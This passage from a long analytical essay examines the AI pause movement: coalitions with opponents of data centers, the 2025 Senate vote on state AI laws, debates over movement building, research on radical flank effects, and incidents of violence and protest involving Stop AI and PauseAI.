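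Strong evidence also suggests that compatible aims help coalitions form. A meta-analysis by Holly McCammon and Van Dyke found that ideological fit was critical and sometimes enough by itself to produce a coalition. McCammon and Karen Campbell studied how American suffragists came to work with the Woman's Christian Temperance Union, which campaigned against alcohol. The two sides at first had conflicting ideas about women's role. The suffragists then began to argue that women differed from men and had special knowledge to bring to politics, an argument that temperance activists found easier to accept.

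In Colorado, suffragists found allies through earlier ties. Many women already belonged to farmers' organizations, and farmers' and labor groups were the base of the new Populist Party. According to the political science site Good Authority, those groups endorsed women's suffrage and Populist legislators voted for it. But allies can also bring a movement opponents, as when brewers opposed votes for women partly because they expected women to vote for prohibition.

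Groups do not always need the same reasons to join a coalition. Jeffrey Haydu studied the American campaign for clean food in the late nineteenth century. Western farmers blamed big business in the East, temperance activists thought impure food made people crave alcohol, and the National Consumers' League appealed to women's duty to protect their households. Haydu concluded that this variety helped the coalition grow. Van Dyke and Amos suggest that loose alliances can tolerate such differences better than groups that plan everything together.

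A shared threat can bring together groups that would otherwise avoid each other, but they may separate when the threat passes. Michael Heaney and Fabio Rojas found that an American antiwar coalition dissolved after Democrats won the White House, because many of its members had seen Republican leadership as the problem. The evidence on resources is harder to interpret. Poor groups have more reason to pool what they have, but coalitions are more common when resources are plentiful, because coalition work takes time and money.

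Much of this research consists of case studies, often of coalitions that formed, so it cannot show how often the same conditions failed to produce one. Van Dyke and Amos also found few studies of right-wing coalitions and little research on whether breadth leads to success. Both gaps matter for AI because campaigners hope to unite left and right.

### Opposition to data centers

Resistance to data centers is the broadest part of AI opposition. Tilton (2026), in *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas*, describes data centers as unpopular across the political spectrum.

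Local bans on data centers have multiplied, though the available counts measure slightly different things. In June, *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (Chang, 2026) reported over 300 bans and moratoriums since 2023, most from 2026 and many in the Midwest and South. In August, *Data-centre bans top 500 as New York and Texas join in* (Stan, 2026) put the number of towns and counties that "block or restrict" data centers above 500. In October, *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (ABC 10 News San Diego, 2026) gave a slightly lower figure, but it counted only moratoriums and bans, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that towns had lifted restrictions. Five hundred is a little over 1 percent of the roughly 39,000 American counties, cities, towns and townships. Most of the others have probably never had a developer ask to build a data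 center.

Voters have been just as hostile to data centers. By November 4, 46 of the 47 local ballot measures on data centers that voters had decided produced results favoring tighter controls, according to Ballotpedia figures in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026). These results probably overstate hostility nationwide, since measures tend to reach the ballot where people already object.

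The places that have acted differ a great deal. The council of Edmond, Oklahoma, voted 5–0 to extend its moratorium until June 2027. Boise, Idaho, adopted one even though nobody had applied to build a very large data center there. The Memphis council rejected an 18-month pause on a 6–6 tie, then passed a 135-day pause by 7 to 5.

Greenwood's list of concerns includes electricity, water, noise, emissions and the cost of new infrastructure, but not job loss or loss of control over AI.

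New York became the first state to impose a moratorium on large data centers when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order on July 14, 2026. The moratorium will last up to a year, according to ABC11's *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026). It applies to data centers that draw at least 50 megawatts. The state's environment department will not give them discretionary permits unless it had already judged their applications complete, according to SiliconANGLE's *New York becomes first US state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026). The order exempts manufacturing, research, education and health care, as RCBJ's *Governor Hochul Signs Executive Order Imposing One-Year Moratorium On Large Data Centers* notes. It also directs officials to study the environmental effects of data centers, according to ECOS's *New York Governor Issues First Statewide Moratorium on Large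 Scale Data Centers*.

The legislature had already passed its own one-year moratorium on June 4, by 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly (Best Law Firms, *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*). Democrats held 41 Senate seats, so at least three Republicans must have voted for it. In early December, a stricter bill, probably the same one, was on its way to Hochul (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*). Unless she signs it, the moratorium depends on an order that she can withdraw and that will expire by July 2027. There seem to be no reports of a lawsuit against the order.

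Stan names Republican-governed Texas as a second state where the fight has gone statewide, but Aton (2026), in *Coming to a county near you*, found governors and lawmakers in other states hesitant to follow New York.

The research on coalitions explains why this opposition is so broad. A proposed data center threatens a specific place at a specific time. Neighbors often know each other already, and attending a council meeting takes little effort. They only have to agree that the council should refuse permission. As in the clean food campaign, a farmer can worry about a well and an environmentalist about the climate, and neither has to persuade the other.

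The apparent national coalition is mostly hundreds of local coalitions whose members have never met. Each can be broad, but they do not yet act together on a single demand. They have also delayed very little construction so far, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*.

A few people connect opponents of data centers to the pause movement. Sanders called for a national moratorium on data centers in December 2025, met Yudkowsky and Soares at MIRI's offices two months later, and then introduced a bill with Casar to ban superintelligence. He is well placed to win support on the left, but may put off conservatives who oppose a data center in their own town.

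### The 99 to 1 vote

A coalition of left and right has already defeated much of the AI industry in Congress. In 2025, Republicans tried to use a large budget bill to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The Senate version tied this ban to federal broadband money. On July 1, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, with Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voting to keep it.

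| Opponents of the ban | Political side | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee | Republican | Children online, and musicians whose voices AI can copy |
| Steve Bannon, former adviser to Trump | Populist right | The power of technology companies |
| 17 governors | Republican | The right of states to make their own laws |
| Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington | Democratic | State consumer protection laws |
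| Labor unions | Mostly left | Protection for workers |

The result makes the Senate look more united than it was. Days earlier, Blackburn had agreed to a five-year version of the ban with Ted Cruz, its main supporter in the Senate. She abandoned the deal after child safety groups and conservatives such as Bannon attacked it. By then the ban was certain to lose, so its supporters had little reason to publicly defend it, and even Cruz voted to remove it.

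Leicht credits the win to genuine public opposition, which Bannon and Blackburn channeled, and thinks PauseAI contributed very little compared with Bannon. The coalition's demand was also easy to support, because members who wanted Congress to leave the states alone did not have to agree on what the states should do. A pause would require them to agree on a new law. The victory was not final, because in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

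### The London coalition

PauseAI and Pull the Plug also chose a general message for their joint march in February 2026. PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told the crowd that they did not agree on everything but had "all arrived at the same conclusion: slow down".

Transformer described a varied crowd at the march. Rachael Kent, an academic who had won a class action against Apple, gave a speech about corporate power that hardly mentioned AI. A musician suggested licensing only legitimate uses of AI. A picture book author feared having no work, while a computing graduate worried most about extinction. Global Action Plan, which coordinated demonstrations against British data centers that weekend, supported the march. Frieda Lurken of Pull the Plug argued that campaigners could discuss both present harms and future dangers.

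Van Dyke and Amos call a coalition formed for a single event an "event coalition". Such coalitions need little ideological agreement, and their members often stop working together afterwards. In the autumn, PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug held separate events two weeks apart.

Neither group seems to have explained the separation publicly, but the most likely reason is that they want different things. PauseAI UK marched to Downing Street for a treaty to halt frontier training. Pull the Plug wants citizens' assemblies, which might reject such a treaty. Both groups can call for a slowdown outside Google, but a march to Downing Street needs a more specific demand.

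PauseAI may also have been reluctant to join an event co-organized by Extinction Rebellion, which is known for civil disobedience, because PauseAI permits only lawful protest. PauseAI UK also had less need of a partner after September. About half of the February crowd came through Pull the Plug, by Miller's account, but by November PauseAI UK had tens of thousands of new sign-ups of its own.

Separate events do not prove that the groups have fallen out. *Coalition dissolution, mobilization, and network dynamics in the U.S. antiwar movement* (2008) examines an actual split. United for Peace and Justice and ANSWER, two American antiwar coalitions, held a joint march in Washington in September 2005, but by the end of that year United for Peace and Justice had announced that it would no longer work with ANSWER. There is no sign of such a break in London.

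Marching separately did not visibly reduce turnout, though the September surge makes the comparison with February unfair. Each separate crowd may have drawn from a narrower range of people than the joint one. Organizers could find out by asking marchers why they came and which other groups they belonged to.

### Leicht's case against a movement

Leicht argued in September 2025 that trying to build a broad movement for AI safety would do more harm than good. Supporters of a movement accept some steps of his argument.

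He starts by claiming that AI safety alone cannot attract enough people for a mass movement, and notes that it has not caught on as a political platform despite plenty of publicity. Alex McCoy, who organizes the left for Humans First, largely agrees. In the spring of 2026, he told Transformer that conversations about extinction among rich technology workers would not bring hundreds of people to a protest. If the count of 1,000 at PauseAI UK's November rally is right, a demand based on extinction risk can now bring out hundreds. PauseAI is still very far from being a mass movement, but Miller's lobbying plan would not require one.

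If concern about safety cannot attract enough people to the movement, others will join for different reasons, such as fear for jobs, environmental concern and dislike of technology companies. Hardly anyone disputes this, but people disagree about whether it matters. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that warns the public about extinction, thinks campaigners have to "take side roads to get to the destination". Fournes openly welcomed the mix of motives in London.

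McCoy calls job loss, surveillance and data centers symptoms of the unaccountable power of billionaire investors and executives. That gives the different groups a common opponent but no common remedy. A government could take power from the billionaires by nationalizing their companies, but the nationalized laboratories could still build superintelligence.

Leicht then argues that a useful demand would have to keep changing. By the time he wrote, a pause at the level of GPT-4 or a fixed limit on training compute would already have been unworkable. Experts can revise a proposal when the technology changes, but members of a movement may see a revision as betrayal. Members also have no visible measure of progress, because nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction. Road safety campaigners, by contrast, can count deaths and move from seat belts to speed limits if too many people still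 die.

PauseAI's demand avoids the first of these problems fairly well. Its pause would end when a condition is met, not at a fixed technical threshold, so PauseAI can change the details without changing its slogan. This does not help with the second problem, because PauseAI could get a law passed and still be unable to show its members that they were any safer.

Leicht cites the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union as an example of a single demand that united people with very different motives. He thought AI safety had no goal as ambitious. Legislators in Britain and the United States have since introduced bills to ban superintelligence, which would be at least as ambitious. But Leave voters disagreed about what should follow Brexit, and Britain took more than three and a half years after the referendum to leave. Supporters of a pause could disagree just as badly about when to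 end it.

Leicht expects other causes to take over the movement because its members have mixed motives and the safety message gives them little that is concrete. He thinks it would add populist demands until AI safety was only one of many or had disappeared. Partners can also change a group's message. In an example from coalition research, the Ogoni people of Nigeria wanted indigenous rights and autonomy, but put more emphasis on environmental damage and economic exploitation to win support from Greenpeace, Amnesty International and others.

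PauseAI would be a small partner in almost any alliance. Its name, which Miller sees as a safeguard, makes it hard for the group to drop its demand for a pause, but politicians could still respond to a broad protest with a law on water use. The evidence for capture is mixed so far. The nurses' union and climate group that backed the October walkout adopted a freeze on AI as their demand, the opposite of what Leicht predicted. In London, the pause movement's partner has kept its own demand.

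McCoy answers the fear of capture by arguing that Congress will legislate on AI anyway and that organized groups will shape the legislation. If the safety community stays out of politics, he says, "its concerns will be left out". In his account, other people are angry about AI whether or not safety advocates try to organize them. This is a persuasive case for seeking allies, but it leaves open how a small group can keep its own demand on the coalition's agenda.

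Leicht's last objection is that movement building could discredit existing support. Politicians care about a few thousand protesters mainly as a sign of what many more voters think. If donors recruited and placed the protesters, politicians may dismiss them as astroturf (a paid imitation of a grassroots campaign) and dismiss genuine concern along with them. Leicht suspects that the 2025 vote on state AI laws would have been harder to win if safety groups had been organizing the populist right beforehand. He also worries that radical protesters would damage the reputation of experts.

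PauseAI can reply that it relies mostly on volunteers and has a very small budget. Its French chapter, which has paying members, is its best evidence of real support. The Future of Life Institute, which has a large paid campaign in several states, is more exposed to the charge. Opponents may make the charge regardless. The investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm funds Leading the Future, has dismissed efforts to publicize AI risks as "propaganda" fueled by "unaccountable dark money", according to Transformer.

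The midterms partly tested Leicht's fear that movement building would lead politicians to treat public anger about AI as fake. After another year of movement building, they had not started to, and candidates of both parties still competed to oppose data centers. But the candidates were mostly responding to residents, whose anger the pause movement had done little to cause, so Leicht could fairly count this as another success for support that nobody manufactured.

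He would prefer a variety of narrow groups, each speaking for one constituency, such as artists or workers. His model is Encode, a youth organization that made progress by backing laws against child sexual abuse material. Such groups are harder to capture and less likely to embarrass safety researchers. They are also unlikely to ask for a halt to frontier AI, so the plan suits people who want better regulation more than people who want a pause.

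### Could AI become a partisan issue?

Climate change shows that a concern shared by both parties can become partisan. In July 1997, the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. In Gallup's polling that year, about half of Republicans and half of Democrats thought the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three quarters of Democrats and four in ten Republicans thought so.

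Politicians probably caused much of this change. Fossil fuel companies and conservative think tanks attacked climate science, Republican leaders increasingly opposed climate policy, and Al Gore, a former Democratic vice president, became the best-known advocate for action. Robert Brulle, Jason Carmichael and Craig Jenkins found that politicians' statements and votes had a large effect on American concern about climate change from 2002 to 2010, while new scientific information had very little.

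AI could follow the same path. Sanders is leading the campaign for a superintelligence ban in Congress, Trump's adviser opposes even Amodei's milder plan, and the Democrats who won in November may want to make AI an issue against the president. If Republican voters start to see a pause as a Democratic cause, the movement could lose much of its support on the right even if the technology doesn't change.

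Several things make a partisan split less likely than it was for climate change. The AI industry has backed candidates of both parties. Bannon and Blackburn have fought it from the right, and Humans First is recruiting conservatives through people they already trust. Data centers also cause local disputes in Republican states, where residents notice higher electricity bills without prompting from national politicians.

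Even if the coalition survives until 2028, that year's presidential election could weaken it. Some Democrats may oppose AI companies partly because they associate the companies with Trump. If a Democrat wins, those people could stop protesting, as many antiwar Democrats did after 2008, while some Republicans might become more willing to protest.

The 2025 Pew poll found a one-point gap between the parties, but this is weak evidence that the gap will stay small. The climate gap was also small in 1997 and widened over about a decade. Members of Congress divided over environmental policy before voters did, so the party split in votes on AI bills in 2027 may give an earlier warning of a partisan divide than the polls.

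## What radical groups do to moderate ones

A group that blocks an office door can change what people think of another group in the same movement that only holds placards outside, which is called the radical flank effect. The effect is positive when radicals increase support for moderates, perhaps by making them look reasonable, and negative when the radicals' bad reputation spreads to everyone in the movement. The sociologist Herbert Haines, in *Radical Flank Effects*, also includes effects on what moderates achieve, such as funding and new laws.

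A group can be radical in its methods, in how much change it wants, or in its rhetoric and unwillingness to compromise (Chenoweth and Schock, 2015, *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?*). PauseAI has a radical aim but allows only lawful protest. Michael Trazzi combined a mild demand with an extreme method in September 2025, when he held a week-long hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office. He asked the company to promise to stop developing frontier models if its competitors did too.

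Disruption also differs from violence, since people can block a road without attacking anyone. Some studies group blockades, property damage and violence together as "radical tactics", so their results may not apply to a peaceful sit-in.

### Money for civil rights groups

Many people believed that militant Black activists had caused a white backlash that hurt moderate civil rights groups. In a 1988 book, Haines tested this by tracking the outside income of seven American civil rights organizations from 1952 to 1970. They ranged from the moderate National Urban League to the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC), the most radical.

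The moderates' income generally rose from 1957. After 1965, income fell at SNCC and the Congress of Racial Equality, both of which had become more radical. Haines concluded that white donors had responded to the radicals by funding the moderates. He made a similar argument about the civil rights laws of 1964 and 1965, which met long-standing demands of moderate groups at a time when many Black Americans seemed to be losing patience with gradual change.

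The financial evidence has large gaps. *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (Morgan, 1990), a review of the book, points out that 46 percent of the income data was estimated or missing. Haines also credited the Black Panthers and Black Muslims with making moderates more acceptable, but neither was among the seven organizations. The timing is also a problem, because the moderates' income started to rise almost a decade before "Black Power" became a slogan in 1966. Growing concern about civil rights could have increased donations anyway. Some of the later increase may also have come from donors who would otherwise have given to SNCC.

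### Experiments with invented groups

Experiments avoid the problem of timing because researchers randomly choose who reads about radicals. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two experiments with 2,772 people in total, one about animal rights and one about the climate. Participants first read about a group whose aims and tactics were each either moderate or radical, then about a second, moderate group that was the same for everyone.

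Radical tactics by the first group increased support for the second, moderate group. Participants saw the moderates' tactics as less radical, identified with them more and, in the climate experiment, were more willing to sign their petitions or attend their events. Radical aims had almost no effect on support for the moderates. In the climate experiment, it was about the same whether the first group wanted to end all fossil fuel use within a year or phase it out of cars and buildings over 15 years. Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public trusts what activists do more than what they say they want.

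*The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments that used invented newspaper articles about a peaceful group and a violent one. The British experiment had 485 participants and concerned food at a university. The American one had 455 and concerned fracking.

| Experiment | Moderates' support beside a peaceful group | Moderates' support beside a radical group | Difference in standard deviations |
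|---|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues, animal rights | 5.01 | 5.25 | 0.14 |
| Simpson and colleagues, climate | 69.3 | 73.2 | 0.14 |
| Dasch and colleagues, Britain | 3.36 | 4.12 | 0.50 |
| Dasch and colleagues, United States | 3.56 | 3.83 | 0.16 |

The scales differ, so the last column is the one to compare. Three of the four differences are small, and the American fracking result could be due to chance. In that experiment, the moderates' gain was clear only among people who already sympathized with environmental causes.

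Radical tactics that raise support for moderate groups can lower support for the groups that use them. In the animal rights experiment, the radical group lost 0.95 points of support, about four times what the moderates gained. If a movement's radicals and moderates want different things, support may therefore move toward the milder demand.

Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their method favored a positive result. Participants read about the two groups one after the other, which made the contrast easy to notice. In ordinary life, someone may hear about a riot and a petition months apart and remember only that both concerned animals. The radical tactics were also harsher than most civil disobedience. In the climate experiment, activists damaged company property and threw stones at employees' cars.

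### Just Stop Oil on the motorway

Social Change Lab studied a real protest, in which the British climate group Just Stop Oil spent a week in November 2022 disrupting the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing onto the gantries above it. The polling company YouGov surveyed the same 1,415 people just before and just after. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) later published the research in a scientific journal as *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*.

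Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, but not of climate policies. If anything, they became slightly less supportive of those policies, though this could be due to chance.

The protest probably caused only part of the 2.6-percentage-point rise, because the COP27 climate summit took place at the same time. Average awareness of Just Stop Oil rose by 0.21 points on the survey's scale, and each additional point of awareness was associated with 0.09 points more support for Friends of the Earth. Multiplying these gives about 0.02 points, a third of the 0.06-point rise in average support. The same share of the 2.6-point rise is a little under one percentage point, which is a rough estimate of the protest's effect. Even that could be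 too high, since people who followed the news closely that week would have heard more about both the protest and the summit.

### Studies that find harm

Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff found in *The Activist's Dilemma* that extreme protest reduced support for a movement. Their six experiments covered causes including animal rights, abortion and opposition to Donald Trump. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, they defined extreme protests as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both, and found that people identified less with a cause after such protests. The dilemma is that extreme actions also attract attention, which small groups badly need.

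Willer and Feinberg also worked on the 2022 experiments that found a benefit for moderates. The two papers' findings are compatible, because people can think less of activists who throw stones while thinking more of those who don't.

Radical tactics may harm only the activists who use them. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies by Nylund and colleagues, with 178 Australian students and 511 British adults. Participants read about either a peaceful rally or activists who blockaded property and spray-painted it. The extreme tactics alienated people from the activists, but the studies found no evidence that they reduced support for the wider climate movement.

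Real violence may harm the wider movement as well as the group responsible. Dasch and colleagues cite research finding that a riot in Barcelona reduced support for the anti-austerity movement, and other research finding that Green parties received fewer votes near sites of environmental sabotage.

Chenoweth and Schock examined 106 mostly nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to remove a government, end an occupation or win independence. Of the 58 campaigns without an armed group alongside them, 35 succeeded (60 percent), compared with 22 of the 48 that had one (46 percent). Campaigns did worst when the armed group came from inside the movement, succeeding in 12 of 29 cases (41 percent). None of these differences is statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

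Campaigns with an armed flank were also smaller, drawing about 50,000 people at their peak, half as many as the others after adjusting for population. Violence may have frightened people away, or activists may have taken up arms because few people were joining peaceful protests. These cases differ greatly from AI politics, since most of the campaigns faced undemocratic governments. But they don't support the idea that violence helps a peaceful movement win.

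### Whether people can tell the groups apart

Much of the disagreement arises because people were judging different groups. Moderates tend to gain support when the public sees them as separate from the radicals, who tend to lose it. If people see only one movement, they can't compare moderates with radicals, and their bad impression of the radicals may extend to everyone.

Friends of the Earth was founded half a century before Just Stop Oil, and 87 percent of the British respondents said they had heard of Just Stop Oil before the motorway protest. Social Change Lab warned that the benefit may be largest in big movements like this one, where people can easily tell the factions apart.

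Moderates can themselves make it clearer how they differ from radicals. Chenoweth and Schock cite a study of the Texas women's movement in which moderates gained access to politicians by publicly distancing themselves from radicals. They also cite Deana Rohlinger's research on the American anti-abortion movement, where moderate groups could benefit from the extreme rhetoric of others but had to distance themselves when the extremists turned to violence.

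A company that wants to discredit a moderate group can portray it as the respectable face of the radicals. Press coverage matters too. *Do Words Matter* (Testori, 2026) found that both activists' tactics and the way the media described them were associated with how people judged climate activism.

Similar names do not always cause confusion. In the animal rights experiment, the moderates were called People Against Cruelty to Animals. When the first group was called Americans Against Animal Cruelty, its radical tactics raised support for the moderates by 0.42 points. When it was called No Animals for Food, the gain was only 0.05 points, but that version of the group also had a more radical aim, so the names may not explain the difference. Participants had also just read a description of each group, and few newspaper readers will have read descriptions of PauseAI and Stop AI.

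### Blockades, trials and hunger strikes

Stop AI, which wants a permanent ban on AGI, is the pause movement's most obvious radical flank. In February 2025, police arrested three of its protesters, including its co-founder Guido Reichstadter, for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. Members later faced trial over their protests there, and the group hoped the jury would have to consider the risk of extinction. In November 2025, someone from the San Francisco public defender's office went on stage at a public event to hand Sam Altman a subpoena for the trial. The subpoena probably got more attention than the blockades.

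Stop AI has also confronted people who share its fears. Transformer reports that a Stop AI protester took the stage at a conference on effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that funds much AI safety work, and insulted a speaker who chaired Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Another protester interrupted an event with Yoshua Bengio. This hostility could help people distinguish Stop AI from mainstream safety researchers, but hardly anyone outside the field will have heard about these incidents.

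Reichstadter and Trazzi were among those who went on hunger strike in September 2025. Reichstadter fasted outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Trazzi told Transformer that a short PauseAI protest had frustrated him, and that companies respond to people who come "every day" and are "actually being annoying". Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind stopped building frontier models.

A hunger strike is drastic, but it harms only the person fasting. Unless it becomes very disruptive, it falls outside Feinberg and colleagues' definition of extreme protest, so their result provides little evidence about its effects. The main dangers to the movement are probably that someone dies or that the public finds the gesture absurd.

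### The lockdown of November 2025

In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a reported threat from someone linked to Stop AI. Stop AI alleged that its co-founder Sam Kirchner had renounced nonviolence and assaulted a colleague. The group expelled him and warned the police and AI companies that he might be dangerous. He then disappeared. No attack on the offices followed, and he was still missing in July 2026.

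Stop AI was clearly right to issue its warning, even though doing so hurt its reputation. The warning also shows how little control a small group has over members it can no longer reach.

PauseAI US responded that it had not worked with Stop AI since that group was founded. But PauseAI had organized a protest with Kirchner in 2024, according to Transformer. The protest may have predated Stop AI, so the statement could be accurate. A reader who learned of the protest might still conclude that the two groups were close.

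Violent language has also caused trouble for more cautious organizations. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, hired John Sherman to run its public engagement. The center soon parted ways with him after it emerged that he had once called burning down AI labs the "proper reaction" to the risks of AI.

### The attack of April 2026

On April 10, 2026, someone attacked OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home in San Francisco with an incendiary device. Police arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas. Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder and attempted arson, and he pleaded not guilty (Ellis, Elinson and Li, *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*, Wall Street Journal, 2026). Officers said they found a document calling for the killing of AI executives. In July, a judge set a date for a preliminary hearing, and new details emerged about the suspect's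 mental health (*Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, ABC7 San Francisco, 2026).

PauseAI and Stop AI condemned the attack and said the suspect had never been a member. The Future of Life Institute also condemned it, according to Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026).

The suspect did have a slight connection to PauseAI. In PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), the group said he had joined its public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though the group had flagged one as "ambiguous", according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). Anyone could join the server, so his activity there is very weak evidence that PauseAI influenced him, but some online commentators called him a PauseAI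 activist because of it.

Ellis and colleagues describe a surge of violent rhetoric and threats in the following months. Five days after the attack, a man slipped into Anthropic's lobby and told a guard he had come to warn someone that one of the company's executives was going to be killed. The encounter ended without violence or an arrest. San Francisco police responded to several other threats against employees of Anthropic and OpenAI.

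These threats do not measure how radical the pause movement has become, because many may have no connection to it. AFP's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026) describes a man who threatened Anthropic's headquarters while talking to its chatbot. He was frustrated with its answers and apparently joking.

### Contrast or guilt by association

If the experimental results apply to AI, PauseAI should look better next to Stop AI, because PauseAI obeys the law and condemned the violence. PauseAI is the obvious choice for a worried person who wants to do something legal. The American fracking experiment suggests that such sympathizers are the people most likely to notice the difference between the two groups.

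This benefit must be small while few people know either group. Suppose one person in ten had heard of Stop AI, and its protests affected those people as much as the motorway blockade affected people who knew Just Stop Oil. Even if the blockade caused the whole 2.6-point rise, PauseAI's support would grow by only about 0.3 percentage points across the population.

Leicht expects radical groups to hurt moderate ones in AI safety. He accepts the research showing that moderates can benefit from radicals when the public sees them as distinct, but thinks this is very unlikely here. Most of the public has never followed the debate, so a dramatic protest may be the first thing people learn about it. Protest groups and policy organizations may also share funders, which would help opponents link them. He notes that the fall of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive and effective altruist,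 damaged AI safety even though the scandal had little to do with AI.

News coverage of the April attack partly supports him. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, introduced Fortune's readers to "two anti-AI groups with similar names" facing questions about the attack. The article reported their denials, but many readers would have first heard of both groups in a story about an attempted firebombing. Stop the AI Race has a name just as easy to confuse with theirs.

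There is little sign of lasting damage, however. The San Francisco march in July 2026, three months after the attack, was apparently larger than the one in March, and PauseAI UK's surge of sign-ups came in September. Senior politicians and AI company employees kept talking publicly about extreme risks, some more openly than before.

This evidence can rule out a collapse in support, but not a moderate loss. Coxon's resignation may have hidden any harm by bringing in far more people than the attack put off. Marchers are also the wrong people to study, because they care enough to learn how the groups differ. A congressional aide who declines a meeting with PauseAI would not appear in any count of protesters.

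Leicht's prediction therefore seems more likely to be right about violence than about blockades. Sit-ins at OpenAI got limited coverage and probably changed few opinions. News of an attempted killing reaches people who have never heard of either group, and it gives opponents a reason to treat every warning of extinction as incitement. If someone died in such an attack, the movement could suffer much more than it did in April.

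### PauseAI as someone else's radical flank

PauseAI is itself the radical group when compared with a policy institute that wants safety testing and transparency rules. The experiments by Simpson and colleagues suggest that this contrast should do little for the institute's public image, because the benefit they found came from radical tactics, and PauseAI is radical in its aims.

Legislators may react differently from survey participants because their job is to compare demands. Amodei's proposal to let the government block dangerous training looks mild beside a bill to ban superintelligence. Haines thought something similar had happened with civil rights laws, when officials chose the more moderate of the demands they faced.

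A radical group can also help moderates by making people talk about an issue. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab gave Transformer the example of Insulate Britain, a group that blocked major roads to demand better home insulation. The public disliked its tactics, and the group said its direct action had not achieved its goals. But Rogers's organization credits the protests with drawing attention to insulation, after which moderate groups made progress and policy changed. Rising energy prices also made insulation more attractive, so it is hard to know how much of this the protests caused.

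If PauseAI's protests helped policy institutes win a testing law, PauseAI would have influenced policy without getting any closer to a pause. Similarly, Stop AI could help PauseAI win a conditional halt, which would fall well short of the permanent ban Stop AI wants.

### How to test it directly

Researchers could adapt the experiments with invented groups to real ones. Each participant would read about either a blockade or a peaceful march, and then read a description of PauseAI. Half would see the groups' real names, and half would see substitute names that are hard to confuse. Participants would then rate PauseAI, a policy institute, a pause and a testing law, and say which group had done what. Asking them again a few weeks later would show whether any contrast they saw between the groups had turned into a vague bad impression.

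Such an experiment would need a large sample. Suppose a blockade raised support for PauseAI by 0.14 standard deviations when the names were distinct and had no effect when they were similar. Researchers would need about 1,600 people in each of the four groups, or 6,400 in all, for an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. If the blockade instead lowered support by 0.14 standard deviations when the names were similar, 1,600 people in total would be enough.

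A survey could also follow a real protest, as in the motorway study. Stop AI sometimes announces its actions in advance, so pollsters could question people beforehand. Attacks are harder to anticipate, but asking a panel the same questions every month would measure opinion before and after one. Researchers should include legislative staff and donors, because a moderate group can lose a meeting or a grant without any change in public opinion.

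## How often protest changes policy

Large movements often influence policy to some degree, but protest is better at getting an issue discussed than at getting a law passed. A movement can change whether legislators debate an issue, for example, without changing whether they pass a law.

| Level | What influence by the pause movement would look like |
|---|---|
| Attention | Newspapers cover frontier AI more than they otherwise would |
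| Opinion | More voters support a halt |
| Agenda | A legislature holds hearings or debates a bill |
| Law | The bill passes, with its main provisions intact |
| Enforcement | Inspectors find and stop a prohibited training run |
| Outcome | Frontier AI advances more slowly than it otherwise would |

The same protest can help a movement in one way and hurt it in another. Fuller (2005), in *What Works?*, describes Doug McAdam and Yang Su's study of protests against the Vietnam War. The study found that when demonstrators used violence or damaged property, members of Congress cast more votes for peace, but Congress voted on the war less often.

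### Why correlation misleads

In January 1989, a march in Leipzig, East Germany, drew fewer than 200 people. By autumn, weekly marches drew between 110,000 and 450,000, and the Communist government soon fell. *Was It Worth the Effort?* (Giugni, 1998) accepts that the marches mattered, but points out that Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms in the Soviet Union had already weakened the region's governments. The same reforms probably encouraged people to march.

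Protest can look more powerful than it is when the same event leads to both the protest and the policy change. If an AI model shut down a hospital, a large protest and a new safety law might both follow, and the law might have passed without the protest. A shift in public opinion can mislead in the same way, because it can both lead to protests and change how politicians vote.

Comparing what groups asked for with what they got does not show whether their campaigning caused the outcome. *The Political Consequences of Social Movements* (Amenta, Caren and colleagues, 2010) cites research on the US Labor Department's affirmative action rules. Organizations representing Asian Americans, Latinos and American Indians made little effort to have their members included, but the rules covered them. White ethnic groups campaigned for inclusion and failed.

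Claims about the effects of AI protests often leave out other possible causes. Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* credits protesting employees with making Google leave Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI with drones. That is plausible, since the employees could have quit, but the article does not discuss what else may have influenced the company.

### Gamson's 53 groups

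To find out how often protest groups succeed, researchers need a sample that includes forgotten failures. William Gamson drew one for *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975) by picking 53 groups at random from the hundreds that had challenged powerful opponents in the United States between 1800 and 1945.

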